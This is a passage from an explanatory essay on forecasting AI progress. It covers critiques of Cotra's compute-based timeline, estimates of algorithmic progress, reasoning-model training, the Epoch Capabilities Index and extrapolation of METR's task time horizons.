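The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist made a different criticism, that an elaborate model can depend on one or two numbers. Nostalgebraist argued that nearly everything in the report followed from the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. With algorithmic progress alone, the estimated chance of transformative AI by 2100 was 34%. About three orders of magnitude more compute raised it to 52%, and about four orders more raised it to the report's 78%.

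These steps are this large because Cotra had spread the requirement over some 20 orders of magnitude. An input that adds three of them covers about three twentieths of the range and should raise the probability by about that much. Alexander also notes that every forecast has background assumptions and that cheaper computing was a reasonable one, but he accepts the general point. The weak basis for the estimate of algorithmic progress, which Nostalgebraist had mentioned almost in passing, turned out to matter more than the price of chips.

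A sensitivity test could have revealed this earlier, depending on how people ran it. In 2022 Alexander changed six or so assumptions together, and the median moved only from 2052 to 2065. He assumed faster algorithmic progress, which brings the date forward, but also lower spending and slower price falls, which push it back. The changes partly cancelled out, so the model looked less sensitive to its assumptions than it was. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that the model also treated the yearly rates of progress as fixed numbers rather than ranges, which made its final probabilities too confident.

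Lowering the compute requirement while leaving every growth rate unchanged, including algorithmic progress, also gives a date near 2030. In the simplified calculation above, a requirement of about 10^29 FLOP becomes affordable in 2030. Crox's corrected model agrees with current opinion, but this doesn't confirm that the anchors were right, because errors in two inputs could cancel out.

### How to measure algorithmic progress

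Researchers can measure how quickly the compute needed for a given benchmark score falls by comparing models that reached that score in different years. For example, if one model reached a score in 2023 with 10^24 FLOP and another reached it in 2025 with 10^23, the compute needed fell tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year. Such comparisons are difficult because companies seldom publish their compute, and benchmarks rarely last long enough to compare models many years apart.

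With few models to compare, this method can give badly wrong results. Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold, in a year. The difference in compute reflects the two companies' different choices rather than a month of progress.

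Researchers can reduce the noise with a statistical model of how compute and release date together affect performance, but this requires assumptions. Ho's own 2024 study assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that this assumption might have led the study to overestimate the rate by a factor of up to nine.

Several groups have nonetheless produced estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and others, 2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale, the method behind the ECI. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, follows the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) takes the falling price of running open-weight models and divides out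 the falling price of hardware.

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining compute, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pretraining compute | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Least compute for a given capability, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | |
| *The Price of Progress* | Compute to run a finished model | 3-fold | |
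| Ho's overall guess | All training compute | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The two threefold estimates do not confirm each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes both, along with a guess of fourfold from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and treats the agreement among the three figures as a joke because they describe different things. One concerns the compute for training a model and another the compute for using it, and these could easily change at different rates.

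The choice of task and performance level explains some of the spread. Paul Christiano, who helped Cotra with her report, found that modern software would have let a team win the 1995 computer chess championship on about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget, while modern hardware would have let it win on less than a thousandth. Hardware therefore matters more on that test. Software matters more for reaching the 2015 standard of play, because no realistic amount of computing would bring the 1995 software up to that level. Similarly, matching AlexNet, a 2012 network, was an easy goal with little left to improve, while progress at the frontier was much faster.

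Even on one fixed task, the measured rate of progress depends on the unit. METR studied a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss on eight chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, or about 6.5-fold a year. Much of that gain came from using the chips more efficiently, for example through faster code. Two analyses that count operations instead of minutes, and start from the original 2019 model, put the gain at only 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year.

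### Methods that help more at larger scale

Some improvements do little for small models and a great deal for large ones. Gundlach and others compared transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that they replaced. At 10^15 FLOP, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM for the same loss. At 3 × 10^16 FLOP it needed 26 times less. If the trend continues to 10^23 FLOP, the gain exceeds 20,000-fold, and most of it comes from just two changes, the transformer and the better split between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues found. (None of the experiments went beyond 10^18 FLOP, so this is a very long extrapolation.)

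Some of the apparent progress from new inventions may therefore come from a few old ones, whose benefit grows as companies build larger models. This is a problem for effective compute, which treats growth in compute and algorithmic progress as separate factors. If growth in compute partly causes algorithmic progress, a slowdown in compute will reduce both.

The size of this effect depends on how often someone measures. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, so the measured gain is about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company can use the new methods to train a model with only 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 ×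 10^25 to match that model, the gain is 2.5-fold. The difference is modest over one year but could be enormous over a decade in which compute grows a millionfold. Davidson suspects that companies measure over short periods, and wants them to publish the gain with the effect of scale removed.

### Better data or better models

Much of what is called algorithmic progress seems to come from better training text rather than new model designs. In Patel and Han's experiment, the 12.0-fold gain from data and the 3.7-fold gain from model recipes were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years. That is 1.9-fold a year, far below most of the estimates in the table.

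The small scale of the experiment probably accounts for some of the shortfall. Patel and Han think that model research mattered mainly because it allowed much larger training runs without breakdowns, a benefit that doesn't appear in small models. They expect the experiment to overstate the benefit of better data, because a small model has limited capacity and gains a lot from careful filtering, while a large one can absorb plenty of mediocre text. The experiment also left out post-training, and Patel and Han did not study synthetic data, which is text generated by other models.

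That omission could matter a lot. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of the training compute. Researchers normally count only the small model's compute, so the reduction appears as algorithmic progress even though someone had to train the larger model first. Such gains help companies catch up with the leader, but they don't necessarily help the leader build a better model. MIRI's high figure is explicitly about catching up, so a forecaster who used it to date the first transformative model would probably expect that model too soon.

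The rate of algorithmic progress, the input most responsible for the error in Cotra's forecast, remains very uncertain. Ho gives an 80% chance that it lies between 2-fold and 50-fold a year. Combined with the measured growth in training compute, the low rate would close a gap of 12 orders of magnitude in 14 years and the high rate in about 5. At the high rate, transformative AI would have arrived in 2025. Since it didn't, either progress was slower or the gap was wider.

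### How long compute can keep growing

The supply of chips is still rising fast. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined computing power equaled that of 2 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and was twice the previous quarter's total. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from more powerful TPUs.

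The supply of chips can grow without training runs getting larger. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 2 million of them running for 100 days at 40% of full speed would do about 7 × 10^27 FLOP. That is about 70 times 10^26 FLOP, and most of 2026's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26. But companies also need chips for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers, so a forecaster who knows how many chips have shipped still has to guess what share will go to the largest run.

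Cotra's model has no separate terms for electricity, chip factories or text. It assumes that money can buy them, so a shortage would appear only as a higher price. The model caps spending on the largest training run at 1% of US GDP, now about $300 billion. If compute keeps growing at the measured rate of 3.6-fold a year and its price halves every 2.5 years, budgets must grow about 2.7-fold a year, assuming runs don't get longer. At that rate, the cost of the largest run would rise from $1 billion to the cap in less than six years.

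Text may be the harder limit for models as large as Cotra imagined. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a network with 10^15 parameters would need 20 quadrillion tokens. Training it would take 1.2 × 10^32 FLOP, very close to her short-horizon anchor. Patel and Han say today's large runs use hundreds of trillions of tokens. They point out that the stock of internet text is fixed, that filtering can improve it only so far, and that repeating a small, heavily filtered collection dozens of times gives worse results. They have no particular reason to expect synthetic data to fall short, but they consider the question crucial and unanswered.

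A slowdown in any of these would affect the date more than one would expect from the raw figures, because some methods work better at scale, so slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress. If growth in training compute fell to 1.8-fold a year, and algorithmic progress fell from 3-fold to 2-fold as a result, effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, the pace that Cotra and Davidson had assumed.

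## Reasoning models and the claims in 2024 that scaling had stalled

In late 2024, a debate began over whether AI progress had stalled. Journalists reported that the leading companies were gaining less than they had hoped from larger models, and several prominent researchers agreed. Two months earlier, OpenAI had released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. Over the following year, most of the company's progress came from the method used to train o1.

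### What people had seen

On 9 November 2024, The Information reported that Orion, the large model OpenAI was preparing as a successor to GPT-4, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Two days later, Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had long argued for larger models, as saying that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Bloomberg then reported that new models at Google and Anthropic were also falling short of expectations. In a conference talk on 13 December, Sutskever said that pretraining "as we know it" would end, because chips keep improving but there is only one internet to supply training data.

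All of these were claims about pretraining. Marcus claimed more broadly that language models had reached the point of diminishing returns he had long predicted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "there is no wall", and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, spoke of a new scaling law for the computation a model uses while answering. Sutskever and Altman could both be right, since a company can improve its models in other ways even when pretraining improves them less than expected.

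Progress had looked slow. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the ECI for more than three times as long as any model since. The record rose only from 126.2 in March 2023 to 128.8 in May 2024 (each score is uncertain by several points). Soon after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, Nesov, who forecasts AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, wrote in *What o3 Becomes by 2028* that all the contenders had only caught up with GPT-4 that year. But he did not expect training text to run short soon. He estimated that o3's base model had used between 8 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and that a shortage of text would not seriously interfere with scaling until about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, at least 15 times more.

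The news reports did not show that scaling laws had failed. Scaling curves flatten as compute grows, so a disappointing model may still perform exactly as its curve predicts. An outsider would have needed the model's loss and compute to check this, and the companies published neither.

OpenAI published its losses two years later. They had hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and Mowshowitz concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Raschka, who had been saying for a year that pretraining was "not plateauing, but it's boring", wants to see the same losses plotted against compute. That would help show whether extra compute had stopped helping or OpenAI had not managed to use it. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) calls it basically common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for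 two years. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR notes in an update that Anthropic's loss kept falling over the same period. So the stall was probably at least partly a problem at OpenAI.

Even Orion, which OpenAI released as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, scored 137.6 on the ECI, two points above the trend for models without reasoning. But o1 had scored 142.7 two months earlier. OpenAI also charged 30 times as much for text sent to GPT-4.5 as for text sent to GPT-4o.

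### Training on checkable problems

To make a reasoning model, developers start from a pretrained model and give it problems whose answers a program can check, such as math questions with numerical answers or coding tasks with tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, writing out its working before the answer. The program gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.

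One common version compares each attempt's reward with the average reward for the same problem. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The procedure makes everything the model wrote in the correct attempts more likely, including useful habits such as checking a result or abandoning a bad approach. If all eight attempts fail, their rewards all equal the average and the model learns nothing. The base model must therefore solve a problem at least occasionally for training to work on it, which is one reason pretraining still matters.

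The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of this method in January 2025. Its researchers applied reinforcement learning to their pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first showing it human examples of reasoning. The share of problems the model solved in the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its written reasoning also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the researchers rewarded only correct answers in a set format.

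### More computation for each answer

Long working uses more computation each time someone asks a question. The user can also pay for several complete attempts and take the most common answer, or use a second program to choose the best one. In OpenAI's announcement of o1 in September 2024, these options gave the following results on the AIME:

| Model and method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one attempt | 12% |
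| o1, one attempt | 74% |
| o1, most common of 64 answers | 83% |
| o1, best of 1,000 answers by a learned score | 93% |

Extra attempts help most when a program can recognise a correct answer. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 20 of them give an 88% chance of at least one correct answer. Without a reliable checker, the user would have no good way to choose among the 20 answers.

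### Why the loss did not predict it

Pretraining scaling laws predict only pretraining loss and have no term for the compute spent on reinforcement learning or on answering. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki acknowledges that a model's extra reasoning does not lower this loss. Kaplan recommends using loss to forecast a model's strength "after its pretraining", so this recommendation does not cover anything that happens later.

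GPT-4o and o3, with scores of 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the ECI, show how large the omission can be. That version mixes the company's internal tests with public ones, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, but Epoch AI's own index shows much the same pattern:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 113.0 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 126.2 |
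| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 128.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137.6 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 147.1 |

The GPT-3.5 score is from the June 2023 version. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the loss fell by 0.08 and the score rose by 13 points. At that rate, the 0.002 difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 would correspond to about a third of a point, but o3 scored 18 points higher.

OpenAI doesn't disclose which models share a base, so outsiders infer it from prices and from how recent each model's knowledge is, according to AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models*. Nearly a year also passed between the releases of GPT-4o and o3, so other improvements may have contributed. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 allow a cleaner comparison because they had the same pretrained base and came out less than a month apart. V3 scored 133.1 and R1 scored 139.7. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, but oaoage's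 *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists their scores on Anthropic's version as 130, 133 and 140.

Other technical knowledge did correctly suggest that progress would continue, including Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem about written steps. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) found that programs playing the board game Hex could use extra computation during play in place of computation during training. The announcement of o1 included graphs on which its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose fairly steadily with each multiplication of the compute for reinforcement learning or for answering. Those graphs, published two months before the debate about a wall, gave good reason to expect further gains. However, they covered only that competition, and their compute axes had no numbers, so nobody outside OpenAI could calculate how large the gains would be or what they would cost.

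### How the index is built

No single benchmark covers the whole period well, because early models score close to zero on hard tests and recent ones score close to 100% on easy tests. The ECI gets around this by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. Epoch AI compares the approach to item response theory, which researchers use to compare people who have taken different exams. The expected score is

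1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise with ability. When C equals D, the model scores 50%.

Suppose a is 0.1 for two imaginary benchmarks with difficulties of 130 and 150. A model with an ability of 150 should score 88% on the easier benchmark and 50% on the harder one. If a new model has been tested only on the harder benchmark and scored 73%, its estimated ability is about 160, and the formula predicts a score of 95% on the easier one. The index can therefore compare models that have never been tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores connect the benchmarks.

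The index drew on nearly 40 benchmarks at launch, and Epoch AI now lists 59, with scores for 264 models. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Epoch AI warns that developers can make their models look more capable than they are by training for particular benchmarks. The size of a point depends on the formula, so if the index rises twice as fast, that doesn't mean that models are becoming useful twice as fast.

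### Testing for a break in the trend

Epoch AI compared eight candidate curves to test whether progress had sped up. For the ECI, it first fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024, then added one model at a time and fitted them again. Each curve was judged only by its errors on models not yet used to fit it, so a curve that bends merely to follow past scores should do badly.

The four measures were the ECI, METR's time horizon (the length of task that a model completes half the time), an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, the line for reasoning models started higher than the line for ordinary models and rose two to three times as fast. The general conclusion held when Epoch AI selected the models in four ways. However, some smoothly accelerating curves fit the data nearly as well as the two straight lines,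 so the test could not determine the exact shape of the speed-up.

WeirdML V2 showed no break, possibly because models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions on which companies had not concentrated their reinforcement learning. The data may also be too weak to show a break, since they cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared. The other three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers automatically. Progress may not have sped up as much in work such as writing or legal advice.

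In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. The reasoning trend line was already nearly 5 points higher when o1-preview came out. Extending the non-reasoning trend to 9 June 2026 gives a score of about 144. Claude Fable 5, released that day, scored 162.5, which would have taken almost three more years to reach at the non-reasoning pace.

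The cause of the break is less certain than the break itself, because reinforcement learning, long written reasoning and more computation per answer all arrived within a few months, and the index cannot separate their effects. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the pace rose from about 8 to 15 points a year, but it put the change in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, and suggests that both cases reflect large-scale reinforcement learning arriving at different times. Epoch AI's scores fit this timing. Anthropic's best models gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, then about 22 a year up to Claude Fable 5.

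### Scaling laws for the new method

When it released o3 in April 2025, OpenAI said that reinforcement learning showed the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pretraining. The company had increased both training compute and reasoning at answer time by another factor of ten. Forecasters then needed to know how long such increases would keep improving performance.

Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran the first large public study, which took more than 400,000 hours of chip time. They found that a model's success rate on problems held back from training follows an S-shaped curve, which rises towards a ceiling. Some choices in the training recipe change the ceiling, while many others only change how quickly the model approaches it. Small experiments can therefore favour the wrong recipe, as in this invented example:

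| Chip-hours | Recipe A (ceiling 60%) | Recipe B (ceiling 70%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 53% |
| 100,000 | 60% | 68% |

Khatri and colleagues used their best recipe for a run of 100,000 chip-hours, fitted a curve to the first half, and accurately predicted the rest. This extrapolation was much shorter than the ten-thousandfold one used to predict GPT-4's loss. It also covered only problems similar to those in training, so it doesn't show how far the model's skill carries over to other work.

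Two other analyses led to forecasts of a slowdown. *How Far Can Reasoning Models Scale?* (May 2025), by Josh You of Epoch AI, noted that compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every few months, which was possible because it started from a small amount. If pretraining uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses 1, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to 110. A second tenfold increase raises it to 200, and a third to 1,100. The article forecast that growth would slow, perhaps within a year, to about fourfold a year, the rate at which the largest training runs were growing.

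The philosopher Toby Ord made a more pessimistic argument in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025). On OpenAI's graphs for o1, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the score only about half as much as a tenfold increase in compute per answer. Matching the gain from 100 times more compute per answer would therefore take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Ord estimated that a gain as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next would take roughly a million times more. He thought the cheap increases were nearly over, since xAI had said that Grok 4 used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Companies could still use more compute per answer, but they would have to pay for it every time someone used the model.

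### How the forecasts stand in late 2026

The predicted slowdown has not appeared in the ECI. The best score rose from 150.3 in October 2025, when Ord published his analysis, to 162.5 in June 2026. By mid-August no model had beaten that score and the trend line had reached 164.5, but the two-point gap is well within the line's margin of error.

The clearest evidence against an early slowdown comes from 2025, when OpenAI's loss was still nearly flat. Its best model scored 142.7 in December 2024 and 155.1 a year later. So for at least a year after o1, progress continued at nearly full pace with little help from better pretraining. This doesn't refute You's forecast about compute, because OpenAI has not said how much it used for reinforcement learning, and better training recipes or better problems to train on could have made up for slower growth in compute.

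Spending on inference, which means running a finished model, is harder to judge. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues against Ord's concern. One reader proposed checking whether the cost of completing METR's tasks is growing faster than the length of the tasks. If it is, longer tasks will eventually become too expensive to be worth giving to a model, even if it can do them.

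The evidence has been harder to interpret since early 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling about seven times faster than before, but the ECI's growth did not speed up at the same time. According to Techkoll, METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, and that OpenAI's models have varied in how much they rely on this skill versus pretraining. The ECI's steady growth would also fit Ord's forecast if gains from reinforcement learning had begun to fade just as pretraining improved.

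## Extrapolating METR's time horizon

METR measures progress by the length of tasks models can complete, whereas a gain of 14 points a year on the ECI doesn't show what new things they can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that it completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the best models had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, and people have extrapolated that trend ever since. The extrapolation has become the best-known forecast based on measured performance alone, without figures for compute or loss or a theory of how the models work.

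### How METR measures a horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the figure. For example, attempts of one, two and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

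In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a co-author of the 2025 paper, describes some of the tasks. One of the shortest, picking out the file that probably contains a password, takes a few seconds, and GPT-2 could do it in 2019. Writing a script of 20 or 30 lines to process a small table takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. One of the longest is repairing a neural network in which the numbers that represent words are in a scrambled order. An engineer needs about eight hours to do a decent repair.

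METR then gives each model software tools, runs it six times on every task, and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve relates the success rate to the logarithm of the task's length, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty. It can be written as

1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time the task takes people, h is the model's horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. Suppose h is two hours and k is 1. The model then succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, so its 50% horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is half an hour.

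A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

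The AXRP interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that time is a poor measure of difficulty. Far fewer people can solve a simple differential equation than can multiply two-digit numbers, but those who can may need no more time. Rein replied that METR leaves out expertise on purpose, because models already answer questions that very few people can, yet fail at ordinary jobs with many steps. METR wanted a measure closer to the number of steps.

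### The forecast and what followed

In March 2025 the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of a little under an hour. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that such models could do some tasks that take experts hours, but were reliable only on tasks that take experts up to a few minutes.

Growth has been faster since then, though how much faster depends on the tasks and the starting year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models. The ranges in brackets are METR's 95% confidence intervals.

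| Trend fitted to models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 2019 figure for the revised tasks still uses the old measurements for the earliest models. The new tasks made older models look weaker and recent ones stronger. The estimated time horizon fell 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose 55% for GPT-5. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

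The choice of doubling time makes a large difference to a forecast. Starting from one hour in March 2025, a forecast for December 2026 covers 21 months. Doubling every seven months gives 8 hours, doubling every four months gives about 38, and doubling every 89 days gives nearly 150.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the latest horizons from METR's data file. Here are the successive record holders, with what the two slower rates predicted for the month when each came out:

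| Model | Release | Seven-month doublings | Four-month doublings | Measured horizon (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.2 hours | 4.0 hours | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.0 hours | 6.7 hours | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 3.6 hours | 9.5 hours | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) |

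A seven-month doubling time gave predictions that were too low for all four models, below even the bottom of the measured range. By April 2026 the longest recorded horizon had passed the 8 hours that this trend predicted for December. A four-month doubling time gave much closer predictions, though they were still too low for all four models. Its prediction of 38 hours for December is harder to check, because METR recorded no new horizons between May and early October 2026 and then changed the tasks.

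In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, used the same line to forecast the time horizon at the end of the year. The long-run rate implied a little under 20 hours. She raised this to 24 in case the recent pace continued, and gave a 20% chance of more than about 40. Weeks later, Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. By March, the forecast already looked much too conservative to Cotra, who wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

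### Uncertain horizons, a steadier slope

The range for Opus 4.6's time horizon covers three and a half doublings. Extrapolating from that model alone, with a doubling time of four months, could therefore give dates anywhere within a 14-month span, even if the doubling time is exactly right. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* argues that the test can't separate models that plainly differ. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4 and was obviously more capable, but their ranges overlap substantially. The post accepts that the trend is visible over several years, but objects to drawing conclusions from a few months of data.

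The doubling time is less sensitive than the horizons to errors in the human times. METR's calculation treats each human time as exact and ignores failed human attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026) dropped both simplifications in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

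Multiplying every human time by the same number shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grew with task length would change the slope, much as the faults in the 2020 scaling law did by affecting small models most. ErnestScribbler describes one such error that the available data can't rule out. METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. They would have finished sooner, so the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than METR reports.

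METR also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) instead estimates this relation from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly rose across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily across shorter and longer ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

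On the revised tasks, GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from two years later, has a horizon of 60 minutes. About three of the four doublings between them fell within the easy stretch. So some of the faster growth measured since 2023 may come from the choice of unit, but this can't explain the later growth from 1 hour to 17 hours.

The ECI's growth also sped up in 2024. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* questions whether this independently confirms the speed-up in METR's time horizon, because people design benchmarks with current models in mind, which could distort both measures in the same way.

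### Running out of long tasks

The revised set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR has human times for only 5 of them and uses estimates for the rest. When a model solves nearly every task, the length at which it would fail half the time is longer than most tasks in the set, so the estimate of that length depends on a few failures. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and the current record is 17.4 hours.

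Adding longer tasks is expensive. If three people each spent 200 hours on one task at $150 an hour, and all of them finished it, timing that task would cost $90,000. Long projects are also harder to score, because a program is less likely to be able to mark the result as right or wrong.

METR's update of 20 November 2026 tried to address both problems. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the update added tasks estimated to take humans much longer, and more open-ended ones that need judgement. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding.

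In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. But these judgments aren't measured in hours, so nobody can plot them on the graph or calculate a doubling time from them. Matt Putz, one of the update's authors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

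### From passing tests to useful work

A common objection is that nearly all the tasks involve software, the field in which AI companies have tried hardest. METR chose software partly because programs can score the results and partly because it worries most about AI that can do AI research or break into computers. Rein accepts that the focus on software may overstate what models can do elsewhere, but adds that if the companies' training methods are general, they may carry over to other work without much difficulty. METR has since found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

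The tasks are also cleaner than most jobs. They come with full instructions and a clear test of success, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project. Its agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. METR's finding that maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing repairs on SWE-bench Verified shows how much this can matter. If the same were true at every task length, even a model that passed every test would produce usable work only half the time. A model that also failed some tests at every length would stay below 50% throughout, so it would have no 50% horizon for usable work at all. (Some of the rejected repairs may need only a little human feedback, so this is a harsh way to count.)

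Even a 50% success rate is too low for most purposes. Metavert gives these horizons for 80%:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so requiring a higher success rate delays the forecast dates without changing the slope. The growth rates have been similar over several years, but not from one model to the next. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon barely changed. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result.

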